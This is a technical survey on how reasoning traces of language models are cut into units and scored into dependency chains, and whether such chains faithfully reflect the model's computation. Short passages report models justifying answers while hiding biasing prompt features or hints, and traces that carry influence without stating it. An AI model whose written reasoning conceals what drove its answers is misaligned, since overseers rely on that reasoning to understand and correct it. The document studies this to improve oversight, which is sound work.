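# Splitting chain-of-thought reasoning into dependency chains, and whether the chains are faithful

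## What a dependency chain is and what would make it faithful

A dependency chain is a sequence of steps, taken from the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, in which each step depends on the one before it. Researchers build these chains because the full reasoning is long and tangled, and someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer needs something shorter. How a method defines "depends" largely determines whether its chains are faithful to the model, and the definition differs from one method to the next.

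### How a model comes to write its reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a comma. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A program picks one of them (the likeliest, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) writes this loop as S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>), where S<sub>k</sub> is the text so far, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". The same loop produces both the reasoning and the answer.

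At each token position, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Attention lets the computation at one position use activations from earlier positions, weighted according to the content. In the standard design, attention reaches back to the first word of the question, so each token can in principle depend on every token before it. The architecture doesn't show which of these dependencies matter.

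Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who, between wipes, can only read a whiteboard and add one word to it. Only the words on the board carry over. (Real systems keep a cache of earlier activations to save time, but a fresh run over the same tokens would reproduce it exactly.) Someone reading the board sees the words but not the thinking that produced them.

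Reasoning models are language models trained to write at length before they answer. What they write is usually called a chain of thought, but we call it a "trace" here because we need "chain" for something narrower. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 traces that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote on hard mathematics problems. They averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

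### Four sentences about pens

Suppose a question describes three boxes with four pens in each, adds that the owner gives away 5 pens, and asks how many remain. The model writes:

1. Three boxes hold four pens each.
2. So there are 12 pens.
3. The question says 5 are given away.
4. 12 minus 5 is 7.

Each sentence here is a unit, one piece of the divided trace. A link score rates how much a later unit depends on an earlier one under a stated method. Four units make six pairs of an earlier and a later unit, and the table of their scores is the dependency matrix. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, too many to read directly. Dropping the weak scores and drawing an arrow for each remaining one gives the dependency graph. On an ordinary reading of the pen trace, the arrows are 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 4. A dependency chain is a single path through that graph, such as 1 → 2 → 4.

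That path leaves out sentence 3, and with it the 5. The same problem arises with any unit that has more than one parent, and such units are common. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used other language models to read 1,260 traces from five models and draw their graphs, and found an average of between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming arrows per unit for every model and task. A chain is easier to follow than the graph because it omits some of those arrows.

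The procedure therefore has four parts: cutting the trace into units, scoring pairs of units, linking those whose scores are high enough, and testing the result against the model. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a simple example of the first three. A rule-based program cuts the trace at words such as "Therefore" and "However" and merges any fragment shorter than 100 characters into a larger one. Every sentence in the pen example is shorter than that, so none would stand alone. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then names the type of dependency in each ordered pair of units (inference, background, repetition and so on, or none) and rates its strength from 0 to 10, and these typed and rated pairs form the graph.

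The scores in that recipe come from a second model's reading of the text, with no test of the model that wrote the trace, so they would be the same if a person had written the four sentences. Other methods get their scores by interfering with the model that wrote the trace. They sample many new continuations from some point in the trace, or hide or delete a unit. The two approaches can produce identical chains that are based on different evidence.

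### Three claims about one chain

Someone who presents 1 → 2 → 4 as the model's reasoning may be claiming that the chain reads well, predicts how the model's outputs change, or matches the flow of information inside the model.

Whether a chain reads well depends only on its text. Twelve follows from three fours, and seven follows from twelve once the reader supplies the 5. Anyone can check this without access to the model, but it is easy to mistake for evidence of how the model produced the text. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell from the text which earlier sentence a later one depends on. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B for grade-school mathematics problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the rest, and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence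 differed in meaning from the original, they counted the original as dependent on the deleted one. Eighty people then answered 50 questions in which they had to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose deletion changed a given later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed on an answer, that answer was right 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%).

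One item shows where part of the gap comes from. The problem concerns a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer for the earlier sentence it depends on was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," though a natural pick is the sentence that repeats the 60 metres from the problem. Deleting that sentence changes little, presumably because the figure is still in the question, whereas deleting the step-by-step remark makes the model open differently. The participants had been given the deletion rule, so they were not simply answering a different question. Still, readers judge dependence mostly by content, while deletion also detects sentences that influence what the model says next.

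The claim about outputs is behavioural faithfulness, which means that the link scores agree with what the model does when someone changes its text. If the arrow 2 → 4 is strong and no other arrow into sentence 4 is, then removing sentence 2 should make sentence 4 ("12 minus 5 is 7") much less probable, and removing sentence 1 should have less effect. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) turn this into a test in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. For each unit, they remove the earlier units that a method ranks highest, up to 20% of all earlier units, and record how far the unit's log probability (the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it) falls. A larger fall means the ranking better captures the model's behaviour.

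Agreement between content and behaviour is a further thing one can measure, and Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, have a formula for it. They first define the semantic support of a step A<sub>i</sub>, written σ(A<sub>i</sub>), as a smallest set of earlier steps whose content is enough, together with the question q, to derive A<sub>i</sub>. The model is under no obligation to keep to that set, since it has the whole history available. Its total dependence on the history then splits in two:

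I(A<sub>i</sub> ; all earlier steps | q) = I(A<sub>i</sub> ; σ(A<sub>i</sub>) | q) + I(A<sub>i</sub> ; the other earlier steps | q, σ(A<sub>i</sub>))

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term on the right is dependence that the content accounts for, and the second is dependence beyond it. The unfaithfulness score is the second term's share of the total, summed over all steps and the answer. For Qwen3-30B on a standard set of mathematics problems, the score was about 18%. That figure may include dependence that few people would call unfaithful, because mutual information also counts anything else that helps predict the wording of a step, such as a habit of notation.

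The pen example shows an ambiguity in the definition of support. Sentence 3 only repeats the question, and sentence 4 can be derived from the question and sentence 2 alone. On a strict reading, sentence 3 is therefore not part of the support for sentence 4, although most readers would draw an arrow between them. Liu and colleagues require that a step be "locally" derivable, which leaves room for either reading. In practice, a language model extracts the graph, so whether the arrow is included depends on the model's output.

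Computational faithfulness is the most demanding of the claims. It requires the arrows to match how information moves through the model's activations. In the pen trace, the activations might already encode the answer 7 by the end of the question. The four sentences would still read well, and "12 minus 5 is 7" would still be correct, but the model would not have needed it. Deleting or editing text cannot fully rule this out. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, point out that an edit may change the answer only because the model rereads a transcript that has become inconsistent. They add that an unchanged answer does not show the information went unused, since it may have travelled by an internal route. When they edited text and directly replaced activations on the same items, the text edits gave the higher estimate of how often a stated step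 matters (88% against 77% for their larger model).

A model may also use its written reasoning differently from how a reader would understand it. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes a sequence of numbers, adds 10 to each before writing it down, and subtracts 10 when reading it back. The program gets the right result, but its notes mislead anyone else who reads them. No one has shown that ordinary traces work like this. The thought experiment only establishes that notes can be useful to a model even if it doesn't use them with the meaning a reader would give them. Building a dependency chain from the plain English meaning of the notes assumes that it does.

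### Levels of causal question, and direct against total effects

There are several ways to ask a model whether sentence 4 depends on sentence 2, and Wei and colleagues sort them into three levels.

At the level of internal representations, the question is whether the activations that represent 12 in sentence 2 feed into those that produce the 7. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) studies this level by building a graph for each reasoning step. The nodes are input tokens, internal features (patterns of activation that a helper network has learned to pick out) and outputs, and weighted arrows show how much one node influences another. The arrows don't directly show how sentences depend on each other, and someone has to interpret them.

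At the level of distributions over trajectories, one repeatedly returns to the end of sentence 1, lets the model write something other than sentence 2, and lets it continue to an answer. This measures how often the model still reaches 7 when it does not first write down 12. It takes a lot of computing because the model must generate new text for every sample.

The remaining level, which Wei and colleagues call local causality, concerns one fixed trace. The test deletes sentence 2, leaves the other three sentences unchanged, and runs the model once over the text to measure how probable "12 minus 5 is 7" now is. Because the model generates no new text, this method takes much less compute. It suits a user who wants one particular trace explained, but it doesn't show what the model would have written instead.

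Results at these levels can differ for the same pair and all be correct. If the model would almost always find another way to say 12, sentence 2 hardly matters across trajectories, but it may matter a great deal in the trace as written.

The levels also treat the sentences in between differently, so we need to distinguish direct effects from total effects. Suppose we change sentence 1 to "Three boxes hold five pens each" and let the model rewrite everything after it. If the model goes along with the change, sentence 2 changes to 15 pens and sentence 4 becomes "15 minus 5 is 10". This is the total effect of sentence 1 on sentence 4, and it is large. If we make the same change but keep sentences 2 and 3 as they were, the model still has "12 pens" in its context and will probably still write 7 in sentence 4. The direct effect is close to zero because sentence 1 influenced sentence 4 through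 sentence 2.

The links in a dependency chain need to be direct effects. If they are total effects, 1 → 4 can get a high score even when step 1 affects step 4 only through the steps between them, and the graph gets many links that skip those steps. Bogdan and colleagues use two methods for this reason. Their resampling scores measure total effects. To isolate direct effects, they leave the text in place but block all later tokens from attending to one sentence, then measure how much the probabilities of each later token change.

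The links that the second method finds are direct only with respect to the text. Blocking attention to sentence 1 doesn't change the words of sentence 2, but it does change the activations there, because they can no longer draw on sentence 1. Sentence 4 uses those changed activations, so some influence that passes through sentence 2 can still appear as a direct link from 1 to 4.

### The older question

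Most earlier work on the faithfulness of chains of thought studied a different question, whether the trace mentions what drove the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises a study by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who put biasing features into prompts. The features influenced the models' answers, but the models justified those answers without acknowledging the bias. The paper also reports that later reasoning models admitted relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model needs its trace at all by cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer, or by removing steps. Wei and colleagues cite that work as evidence that larger models may rely less on their stated reasoning than smaller ones.

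Those studies evaluate the trace as a whole, testing what it omits or whether the answer needs it. A dependency chain describes how the parts of a trace affect one another, and a good result on one question does not imply a good result on the other. A trace might disclose every influence on the answer and still contain sentences that no later sentence uses. The reverse can also happen. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds a hint to the question and splits its effect on the answer into a direct part, measured with the trace held fixed, and an indirect part that passes through the trace. The paper argues that a trace can carry a hint's effect to the answer without mentioning the hint. Such a trace fails the 2023 standard even though its sentences affected the answer.

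## Cutting the written reasoning into units

The pen example was already divided into steps, one per sentence. Real traces contain half-finished equations, asides such as "Wait", and paragraphs with three calculations, so someone has to decide where each unit begins and ends. That decision limits the later analysis, because a dependency matrix records dependence only between units, not within them.

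### Sentences, blank lines and marker words

Bogdan and colleagues split the reasoning into sentences, which averaged about 29 tokens. They preferred sentences to tokens because a sentence is more coherent and often matches a step that a language model picks out when asked to list the steps. They preferred sentences to paragraphs because a paragraph is more likely to contain several steps, which makes it a poor end point for a link. These reasons concern convenience and don't show that the model's computation divides at sentence boundaries. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early for efficiency, objects that a single step in a mathematical argument often takes several sentences.

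Most published work cuts at blank lines, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which uses a panel of models to judge traces. Reasoning models put line breaks between thoughts without being told to. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds that in PRM800K, a large set of mathematics solutions that people marked step by step, the breaks often fall between subgoals. Cutting at blank lines works badly on code and multi-line algebra, where a blank line may fall in the middle of a step. *Reasoning Jury* therefore cuts only at blank lines that follow a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. The method also depends on how a model lays out its text, so two models that reason alike can produce different numbers of units.

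A third kind of rule uses marker words to decide where to cut. The parser in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* does this, then joins any piece shorter than 100 characters to the piece after it, because markers such as "first" and "so" within a short span can belong to one argument. It produced an average of 62.1 units per trace on 545 traces that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for graduate-level science questions. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) combines blank lines with marker words. Its program cuts at blank lines, cuts long paragraphs again at sentence ends next to words like "Therefore" or "Actually", and joins any piece under 12 words to the piece before it.

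The direction in which short pieces are merged affects which dependencies the matrix can show. Suppose a trace has a long calculation, then "Wait, is that right?", then a long check that opens with "Let me verify". If short pieces are merged into the unit that follows, the doubt becomes part of the check, and the matrix can show that this unit depends on the calculation. If they are merged into the preceding unit instead, the matrix can't show the link between the doubt and the calculation because both are in the same unit.

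*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning* describes several attempts to cut the text by meaning, none of which gave boundaries stable enough to use. The attempts used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that similar sentences get similar lists. One attempt grouped the sentences into clusters, and others searched for the boundaries that made each unit most uniform. Similarity between embeddings often depended more on sentence length and recurring marker words than on the content of the reasoning. The paper calls the problem underdetermined because two neighbouring sentences may be separate steps, parts of one calculation, or a step and some connecting talk.

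### Units set by number, by the user or by another model

Sometimes the experiment dictates how many units there are. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, wanted to compare written reasoning with models that reason through a fixed series of six internal states and write nothing down. They cut each written rationale into at most six segments and represented each segment by the model's last-layer activations at its final token. The two kinds of reasoning then have matrices of the same size, with 15 pairs each. (Activations at the final token can draw on everything earlier in the text, so they don't summarise that segment alone.)

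Six units suit short solutions to grade-school problems. In a trace of 144 sentences, six equal segments would hold 24 sentences each. Of the 10,296 sentence pairs, 1,656 would fall within a single segment and get no score, and each of the 15 scores between segments would cover 576 pairs.

Wei and colleagues let the user choose the units, which can be any segments of the model's output, including parts of the final answer. They also divide the question into units, which can have outgoing links but no incoming ones. In the pen trace, sentence 3 only repeats the question's statement that the owner gives away 5 pens. Including the question in the matrix lets the analyst test whether the 5 in sentence 4 comes from sentence 3 or directly from the question. If the question has three sentences, the matrix grows from 6 scores to 18.

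A model can also mark the steps. *TRACES* describes one prompt that tells the reasoning model to write special separators or numbered steps as it goes, and another that tells a model to divide a finished trace. The first gives clean boundaries, but the instruction changes the text, so the trace is no longer the one the model would have written without it. With the second, *Reasoning Jury* points out that the boundaries vary from one run to the next and that the segmenting model may alter the wording while it inserts its markers. Altered wording matters a good deal when the next step is to measure the probability of that exact text. Asking the model for boundary positions and cutting the original with a program would preserve the wording.

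In *Dependency-Aware Chain-of-Thought Compression for Financial Reasoning*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find step boundaries, using chains that people had divided by hand. The network reads the text in both directions, because earlier versions that read only forwards did poorly at boundaries just before a calculation, where only the calculation shows that a new step has begun. A second layer chooses all the boundaries together, which prevents two boundaries in a row or one enormous segment. The program also forbids cuts inside a numerical expression, such as a percentage or an amount of money. Because the network learns its annotators' idea of a step in financial text, it may not work on a geometry proof.

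A unit can also span many traces. Researchers can sample hundreds of traces for the same question, cut each into sentences, and group sentences that mean the same thing, such as "So there are 12 pens" and "3 times 4 gives 12". Each group becomes one unit, and each trace becomes a path from group to group. Unlike the arrows in a dependency graph, the arrows between groups show only which idea came next in the text, and an idea can follow another without depending on it. If the program joins any two similar sentences, a group can grow link by link until it holds sentences with nothing in common. Requiring a sentence to resemble every member of a group before it joins limits this problem.

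### What moving a boundary does to the matrix

A longer version of sentence 4 in the pen trace might read "12 minus 5 is 7, so 7 pens remain". All numbers in this example are invented, including the length of five tokens for each half of the sentence. Hiding sentence 2, which supplies the 12, lowers the log probabilities in the first half by a total of 3.0 and doesn't change those in the second half. The average drop over all ten tokens is 0.3, which is the score for the link from sentence 2.

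If we cut the sentence at the comma, the link from sentence 2 to the first half scores 3.0 ÷ 5 = 0.6, and the link to the second half scores 0. The cut also creates a new link, from the first half to the second. This link will usually score high, because "so 7 pens remain" repeats a figure the model has just written and finishes a sentence it has already begun. If hiding the first half lowers the second by 2.0 in total, the new link scores 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.35, the same text from the same model has no arrow from sentence 2 when uncut, but a chain of two arrows when cut.

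Merging units has the opposite effect. In the pen graph, the chain 1 → 2 → 4 had to leave out sentence 3. Joining sentences 3 and 4 into one unit removes the arrow between them and gives the chain 1 → 2 → (3 and 4), which leaves nothing out. Larger units can therefore make a trace look more linear, because steps outside the chain end up in the same unit as the later step they support.

Unit length also distorts the measured dependence, because a unit's log probability is a sum over its tokens. If hiding an earlier unit lowers the log probability of every later token by 0.1, a 10-token unit loses 1.0 and a 40-token unit loses 4.0, though each token depends on the hidden text to the same degree. Wei and colleagues therefore take the mean over tokens, which gives 0.1 in both cases, and Bogdan and colleagues also average over the tokens of the later sentence. But the mean understates the dependence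 when only one token in a long unit depends on the hidden text. If only the "7" depends on the earlier unit, and its log probability falls by 3.0, the link scores 0.6 in a 5-token unit and 0.1 in a 30-token one.

Neither average corrects for the length of the *earlier* unit. Hiding 40 tokens usually removes more information than hiding 10, so an earlier unit may have strong outgoing links partly because it is long.

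### Comparisons between cuts

Few studies split the same reasoning traces into units in two different ways, and those that do mostly compare something other than the dependency links between units. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis* notes that explicit validation of segmentation rules is still limited.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) has one of the clearer comparisons of paragraphs and sentences as units. The study cut 100 traces both ways and labeled each unit by the mental process it expressed. Cutting by sentence instead of by paragraph raised the average number of units per trace from 111.7 to 182.3. The share of units that expressed a single process rose from 73.2% to 89.0%, which supports Bogdan and colleagues' worry that paragraphs combine separate steps. The overall mix of processes stayed broadly similar, with no category shifting by more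 than about 6%. The matrices could still differ, since a trace of average length has about 16,500 pairs of units when cut by sentence, compared with about 6,200 when cut by paragraph.

The choice of rule made a larger difference in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026). This study repeats earlier work that tracked a model's uncertainty from step to step, but it cut the reasoning at blank lines instead of at marker words. Cutting at every line break would have raised the median number of units from 2 to 8 for a Mistral model and from 7 to 25 for another model. Going from two units to eight increases the number of pairs from 1 to 28. The study excluded 14 chains from one sample, 13 of them because they had fewer than two units. All 14 would have qualified under the line-break rule. The planned analysis of how far the results depend on the rule has not been run.

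Automatic methods seem to agree reasonably well with human step boundaries where researchers have measured this. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a parser based on line breaks, marker words and sentence ends with traces that people had divided. The parser reached an F1 score of 0.87, where F1 combines the share of the parser's boundaries that are right with the share of the human boundaries it finds. If those two shares are equal, the parser would miss about eight boundaries in a trace with 60 human ones and add about eight spurious ones. For *SafeRBench* (2025), a test of how safe models' reasoning is, three experts independently divided 200 traces, and their consensus served as the reference. GPT-4o came closest to it, and the open model Qwen-2.5-72B scored above 0.8, both well ahead of segmenters built on BERT, an older and smaller language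 model. A score against a consensus doesn't show how far the experts differed before they agreed, which would indicate how subjective step boundaries are.

*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning* compares its parser's segmentation with one by GPT-5 Mini, and the two matched on 91.5% of units. Nearly all the disagreements were units that GPT-5 Mini would have divided further, which is expected because the parser merges short pieces. The match is weaker evidence of the parser's accuracy than it appears, because GPT-5 Mini also helped compile the parser's list of marker words.

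### Labelling what each sentence does

Once a trace is in sentences, Bogdan and colleagues sort them by function. They extended an existing scheme to eight categories and had GPT-4o assign them:

| Category | What the sentence does |
|---|---|
| Problem setup | Reads or rephrases the problem |
| Plan generation | Chooses or announces a course of action |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, formula or detail of the problem without calculating |
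| Active computation | Carries out algebra or arithmetic |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, reconsiders or backtracks |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises intermediate results |
| Self-checking | Verifies an earlier step |
| Final answer emission | States the answer |

Active computation made up 32.7% of the sentences, fact retrieval 20.1%, plan generation 15.5% and uncertainty management 14.0%. Problem setup made up 2.4% and final answers 0.7%, which leaves about 15% for consolidation and checking.

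Some units fit more than one category. For example, "The question says 5 are given away" both rephrases the problem and recalls a detail of it without calculating. People often disagree about how to label such units. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring how AI agents reason, three annotators sorted 60 passages into six functions without seeing a model's labels. Pairs of annotators agreed 63.2% of the time on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.470 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). GPT-5.6 Sol matched the majority label 90.9% of the time, which suggests that a model can reproduce the typical human choice even where individuals differ. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses labelled reasoning steps to train models for factual accuracy, had two people give each step one or two of 15 labels. The two chose identical labels for 51.3% of steps. Agreement rose to 83.4% when one person's labels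 only had to include the other's, so much of the disagreement was over whether to add a second label.

In these studies, annotators labelled units that someone else had already cut. Lee and colleagues did the same for the human check in *ReasoningFlow*, giving every annotator one author's segmentation, so the agreement figures cover the labels and links but not the boundaries. The most common disagreement over labels was whether a unit counted as reasoning or something else. For example, two annotators disagreed on whether a sentence proposing to use the midpoint formula was reasoning or planning.

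Confusing planning with calculation matters for Bogdan and colleagues' claim that planning sentences influence a trace more than calculations do. Random labelling errors would mix the two groups and make the gap look smaller than it is. Consistent errors could instead create a gap, for example if GPT-4o tended to label calculations that changed the course of the trace as planning.

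## Scoring links by resampling the rest of the reasoning

A resampling score measures how much the model's continuations change when the model replaces a sentence in its reasoning with a new one. A rollout is one sampled continuation from a given point in the reasoning trace to the final answer. The method requires a model that can continue a partly written trace, but it doesn't require access to the model's activations.

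Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied the idea to single tokens. They proposed that replacing one token with another likely one can change everything that follows. For instance, a story that begins "Billy woke up in a" might be about a summer vacation, while one that begins "Billy woke up in the" might be science fiction. Resampling at every token is impractical for long reasoning traces, since 100 rollouts per token would come to 420,000 for a 4,200-token trace. Bogdan and colleagues resample at sentences instead, which cuts the number by a factor of about 29.

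### Ten problems and twenty traces

Bogdan and colleagues have revised *Thought Anchors* since its first release in June 2025, and the latest abstract differs from the original. All the figures here come from the earlier text.

They ran DeepSeek's model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, and chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect trace, which gave the 20 traces. They sampled 100 rollouts at every sentence. They used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens more than the model's raw probabilities do, and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens.

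Scores based on the answer require problems that the model sometimes fails. If nearly every rollout ends in the same answer, no sentence can change that answer much, and every score will be close to zero. All four sentences in the pen trace would probably score near zero, even if the model used them all. For a similar reason, Bogdan and colleagues ignored the part of each trace after the point where more than 98% of rollouts agreed.

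### Three scores for the effect on the answer

All three scores compare two distributions of final answers using the KL divergence. For distributions p and q it is

D<sub>KL</sub>(p ‖ q) = Σ<sub>a</sub> p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers a. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. (If an answer turns up in the rollouts for p but never in those for q, the formula gives infinity, so in practice one has to add a small constant to the counts.)

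**Forced-answer importance** is the simplest of them. Bogdan and colleagues interrupt the trace just before a sentence and just after it, each time appending a phrase that makes the model state its final answer at once. They repeat this 100 times at each point, and the score is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers. Earlier studies of chains of thought often used this approach. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same method, early exit, to estimate the causal importance of each step.

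**Resampling importance** lets the model finish its reasoning. One set of 100 rollouts keeps sentence S<sub>i</sub> and continues from there. The other set starts just before S<sub>i</sub>, so that the model writes a replacement T<sub>i</sub> and then goes on to an answer. If A is the answer with S<sub>i</sub> in place and A′ is the answer after a replacement, the score is

D<sub>KL</sub>[ p(A′) ‖ p(A) ].

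The replacement often has the same meaning as the original. A model that has written "Three boxes hold four pens each" will usually go on to say that there are 12 pens, however many times we resample that step. The two sets of rollouts then barely differ, and the low score is little evidence of what would happen if the model said something else.

**Counterfactual importance** deals with this by keeping only the rollouts whose replacement differs in meaning from the original:

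D<sub>KL</sub>[ p(A′ | T<sub>i</sub> ≉ S<sub>i</sub>) ‖ p(A) ].

The sign ≉ means "not similar". To measure similarity, Bogdan and colleagues turn both sentences into embeddings with a small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and compute their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A replacement counts as different if the similarity is below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it is the median similarity between removed sentences and their replacements in their data, so about half of all replacements count as different. The cutoff depends on this set of rollouts, and there is no independent reason to think it marks where a difference in meaning begins.

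The half is also unevenly spread, with planning sentences and expressions of doubt having more replacements with a different meaning than calculations and restatements of the problem. When fewer than about ten different replacements remain, the score becomes unreliable, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. It is also likely to be too high, because the KL divergence can't be negative, so chance differences between two small samples push it upwards. The few remaining replacements may also be unusual. In the pen trace, nearly every attempt at sentence 4 would subtract 5 from 12, and the exceptions might be arithmetic slips or sudden decisions to reread the question. The score for sentence 4 would then reflect what follows those exceptions.

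### Why forced answers favour calculations

Calculations had the largest effect when the model was forced to answer, but planning and uncertainty management scored higher than calculation and fact retrieval on counterfactual importance. An example with invented numbers shows how the same trace can give both results.

Suppose a model tends to reach for a formula that doesn't fit the problem. Midway through, it writes "Let me list the cases instead", and some sentences later "That makes 6 + 8 + 5 = 19". Counting only right and wrong answers, and using natural logarithms, the scores might be:

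| Sentence | Right when forced (before → after) | Forced-answer score | Right in rollouts (before → after) | Resampling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me list the cases instead" | 5% → 5% | 0 | 40% → 90% | 0.75 |
| "That makes 6 + 8 + 5 = 19" | 5% → 90% | 1.99 | 90% → 92% | 0.003 |

A model that has to answer immediately after the plan hasn't computed the number yet, so the plan appears to have no effect, and the calculation that supplies the number appears to have all of it. In full rollouts, the plan has already made the right answer likely, and the model will almost always do the addition whether or not this particular sentence is kept. Forced answers therefore show where the answer becomes available, while resampling shows where the outcome is decided. In one of the real traces, about a base-16 number, resampled accuracy jumped at the sentence where the model changed its method,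 but forced answers didn't reveal the change.

Calculations are still important despite both results, since a trace without the addition would fail. Resampling gives the addition a low score because the model reliably produces it. The score reflects what else the model might have written at that point, so finding which sentences the final answer was computed from requires a different measure.

The pattern across categories also appeared in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same ten problems with ten correct and ten incorrect traces. But the problems were still all mathematical, and both models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* reports that the anchors in legal reasoning were mostly sentences that retrieve facts, so the prominence of planning may be particular to mathematics. Position may also affect the scores, because a sentence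 near the end has less reasoning after it to change. Sentences that set up the problem come about a tenth of the way through and scored fairly high, while self-checks come later and scored lower, and final answers scored lowest.

### A score for each pair of sentences

The scores so far rate one sentence's effect on the answer. A dependency matrix needs a number for each pair, and Bogdan and colleagues get it from the same rollouts by asking how often a given later sentence turns up:

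importance(S<sub>i</sub> → S<sup>Fut</sup>) = P(S<sup>Fut</sup> occurs | S<sub>i</sub> kept) − P(S<sup>Fut</sup> occurs | S<sub>i</sub> replaced by T<sub>i</sub> ≉ S<sub>i</sub>).

The future sentence S<sup>Fut</sup> rarely recurs word for word, so the program splits each rollout into sentences, finds the one whose embedding is closest to that of S<sup>Fut</sup>, and counts a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8. If matches occur in 70% of the 100 rollouts that keep S<sub>i</sub> and in 30% of those that replace it with something different, the link scores 0.4.

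The published pseudocode differs slightly from the formula. It uses the rollouts in which sentence i "was removed" but lists no step that discards replacements with the same meaning. The step may be missing only from the description, but skipping it in practice would change the scores. If 60 of 100 replacements restate the original, and a restatement leads to the later sentence as often as the original does, skipping the filter shrinks every link from that sentence to 40% of its filtered value.

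Unlike the KL divergence, this score can be positive or negative. In one incorrect trace, the model is asked how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. Sentence 12, a plan to count the 4s in the units place, raises the probability of sentence 16 ("Starting with the 4's") by 0.39. Sentence 63 concludes that the difference is 187 − 98 = 89 (the right answer is 90). It raises the probability of sentence 64, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", by 0.24. Sentence 64 raises the probability of sentence 65, where the model says it will check every step, by 0.32. But sentence 39, which totals the 4s, *lowers* the probability of a later recount of the hundreds place by 0.22. An arrow from 39 to the recount could hardly mean that the recount relied on the total, since the model recounted despite already having one.

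Some of the reported links are small enough to be noise. When a sentence appears in about half of the rollouts, the difference between two sets of 100 has a standard error of about 0.07, or about 0.09 if the filter discards half of one set. Bogdan and colleagues say four earlier sentences have a "sizeable positive influence" on sentence 32, with scores of 0.11, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10. The standard error is smaller for sentences that appear less often, but a score of 0.06 from 100 rollouts is still weak evidence of a link.

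### The cost

At 100 rollouts per sentence, an average trace of 144.2 sentences needs about 14,400 rollouts. Using each set twice keeps that total from doubling. For example, the rollouts that start after sentence 7 show what happens when sentence 7 stays and what happens when the model replaces sentence 8. Each rollout runs to the end and can be searched for every later sentence, so the same rollouts fill the whole matrix of about 10,300 pairs.

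If each rollout is about as long as the part of the trace it replaces, rollouts average half a trace, or some 2,100 tokens for a trace of 4,200. Analysing one such trace would then take roughly 30 million tokens. The 20 traces would take about 288,000 rollouts, or slightly fewer if resampling stops once the answers have converged.

Pooling many traces makes it possible to sample fewer rollouts from each sentence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, a follow-up to *Thought Anchors*, did this with Qwen3-8B deciding whether to interview job candidates. For each combination of eight résumés and four candidate names, they generated 500 traces and sampled only one rollout from each sentence. They then sorted each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters of similar meaning and averaged the change in the share of "yes" decisions over each cluster. Single rollouts are very noisy,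 but averaging over a cluster with many sentences reduces the noise. Sentences describing a candidate as overqualified strongly shifted decisions towards "no". The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" went with a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the text before it had already determined the decision. This procedure estimates how a kind of sentence usually affects the decision, but doesn't score links between particular sentences in a single trace.

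### What the score misses as a link

A resampling score measures a sentence's total effect, including any effect through later sentences. In the book example, sentence 63 raises the probability of sentence 65 by 0.17, but 63 also leads to 64, and 64 leads to 65. If 63 acted only through 64, and the effects simply multiplied, the score would be 0.24 × 0.32, or about 0.08. The observed score is higher, but only by about the standard error, so we can't tell from the scores whether the graph should have an arrow from 63 to 65 or only a path through 64.

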